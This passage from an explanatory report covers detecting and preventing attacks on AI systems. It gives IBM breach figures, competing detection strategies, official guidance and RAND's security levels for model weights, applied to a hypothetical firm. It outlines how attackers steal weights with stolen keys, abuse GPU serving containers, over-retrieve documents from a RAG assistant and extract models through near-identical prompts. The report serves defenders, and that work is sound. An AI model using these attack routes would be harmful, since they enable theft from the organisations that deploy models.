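Few of the new figures are specifically about AI systems, and the main ones come from the breach-cost study conducted by the Ponemon Institute and sponsored and analysed by IBM, which sells security software and consulting. The latest edition covers 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026 (IBM, 2026).

More than 20% of the organisations in the study, or at least 120, reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications. The study included only organisations that had been breached, so this figure doesn't show how common such attacks are among all companies. Because the category includes applications, a break-in at a customer service chatbot would count even if nobody touched a model file.

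The most common causes of these breaches were compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins (27%) and cloud misconfigurations affecting AI workloads (27%). The thefts and demonstrations at Vertex AI, SageMaker and Fireworks also exploited weaknesses in permissions and keys rather than in the model. If IBM calculated the percentages only among organisations with such a breach, each represents about 33 organisations.

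IBM's headline figure, that one in four malicious breaches was "AI-enabled", counts breaches in which the attackers used AI, mostly for deepfake impersonation and malware. It can therefore include breaches at companies that don't own any models.

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) also puts the average cost of a breach by model inversion at $6 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. Yet MITRE rates model inversion only as "feasible", with no known use by a real attacker. Victims may know of attacks that MITRE doesn't know about, or some may have ticked "model inversion" for a more ordinary leak from an AI application. The second explanation seems more likely to me, but the cost figure isn't enough to confirm it.

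More than half of the organisations said they use AI agents to detect and contain threats. Breaches cost an average of $1.93 million less at organisations that used AI and automation extensively in security than at those that used none. The extensive users may also have had larger security teams and better logs, which could explain the difference. Neither figure measures how quickly an organisation can revoke a stolen key.

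### Three proposed remedies

Security specialists disagree about what most needs fixing. In November 2025, Raae_ and Chavarria wrote of threats to AI systems: "It's not about new telemetry; correlation is what matters." Telemetry is the records that systems send to monitoring tools. On this view, companies already have most of the evidence and need to connect it, by linking an alert about an AI service to the same person's logins and file activity.

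In March 2026, Sharma and Sedai wrote on the same Microsoft blog that the problem was "what we've decided counts as signal". The 86-second theft left records, but they were the kinds that security teams had learned to ignore. Joining those records won't help if the software has already discarded them as routine.

A third group, including Zhang and colleagues, wants companies to collect more data. The Cloud Security Alliance similarly argues that traditional detection and response tools work poorly against AI agents, and that companies should treat each agent as an insider with privileged but limited access.

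Elastic is closer to the first two positions, since it relies on its existing rules but wants alerts for suspicious outcomes even when approved programs cause them.

The positions overlap more than their slogans suggest. The post that dismisses new telemetry also asks customers to turn on prompt and response capture, because seeing this data is "the difference between speculation and evidence". It warns that field names differ between customers' systems, so a query that joins records may fail until someone tests it locally.

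Most of this advice comes from organizations that could benefit commercially from it. Microsoft sells the Defender products that capture prompts and join the records. Elastic sells a SIEM, which becomes more valuable if defenders only need their existing records in one searchable place. The Cloud Security Alliance offers training alongside its report on the Hugging Face incident. Zhang and colleagues are university researchers with no product to sell, but they also don't have to pay for the storage or read the alerts.

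The right remedy depends on the type of theft. If an intruder uses the training jobs' key to copy Tarnside's fraud model while no job is running, matching the read log against the job records would reveal the theft. This requires no new kind of record, but Tarnside must already have turned on the read log, a condition that can be easy to miss when the records are called "existing".

A malicious package in a serving container calls for the second remedy. However, relabelling an event as suspicious is only practical if the event is rare. Sharma and Sedai found that containers on GPU machines have extensive rights over the host because the architecture requires it. Anyone who takes over such a container often controls the whole machine without having to break out. An alert for every container with those rights would go off constantly on the machines that matter. Tarnside would do better to prevent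 serving containers from installing packages.

Tarnside does need new records for the complaints assistant, because the storage log doesn't show which user asked for a letter. Zhang and colleagues propose recording the user, query and document together for each retrieval, and checking whether the user was allowed to see the document. They also propose looking for unusually broad queries designed to retrieve as many documents as possible.

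Detecting theft through a model's answers also requires new records. Zhang and colleagues suggest looking for successive prompts that differ by only a word or two, and for answers to one user that vary unusually little. A count of requests can't reveal either. But developers testing an application also send nearly identical prompts, so defenders would need to check these signals against normal work, as they would any other signal.

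### What official guidance asks for

Governments and standards bodies have published advice that covers most of the chain, though they leave the hard numbers to each company.

In April 2024 the US National Security Agency, CISA, the FBI and partner agencies from four other countries issued *Deploying AI Systems Securely*. It is mainly for organisations that run AI systems developed by someone else. It advises them to log a model's inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors, automate alerts, isolate the storage that holds the weights, and bring in outside experts for audits and penetration tests. Logs of inputs and outputs would help Tarnside find someone imitating its fraud model, but isolated storage with its own read log would help more against someone copying the weights file.

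NIST released a preliminary draft of its *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* in December 2025. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. The draft builds on NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary list of outcomes that organisations should achieve, such as keeping inventories, producing logs for monitoring, correlating information from several sources, learning from tests and exercises, and containing incidents. A company could use the framework to find which of these it lacks, but the framework doesn't specify which model files to log, how long to keep the records or how quickly to revoke a key.

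Singapore is preparing a technical reference called *Cybersecurity Practices for Large Language Model Applications*, from which Zhang and colleagues took their list of threats.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Sella Nevo and colleagues from the research organisation RAND, sets out five security levels for protecting model weights. Each level describes the attackers a system should probably be able to stop.

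| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the world's leading cyber powers |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable of those powers |

Nevo and colleagues recommend that companies developing the most advanced models keep all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems, give fewer people access, run insider-threat programmes, and hire outside red teams that imitate realistic attackers.

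Few banks or card companies need to protect a fraud model against a foreign intelligence service. But SL2 would be too low for Tarnside, because fraud rings and departing data scientists are both SL3 threats. Its exercise simulated only an outsider with a stolen key. To test its defenses against insiders, Tarnside would also have to stage a theft by an employee who is authorized to open the real model and does so every week.
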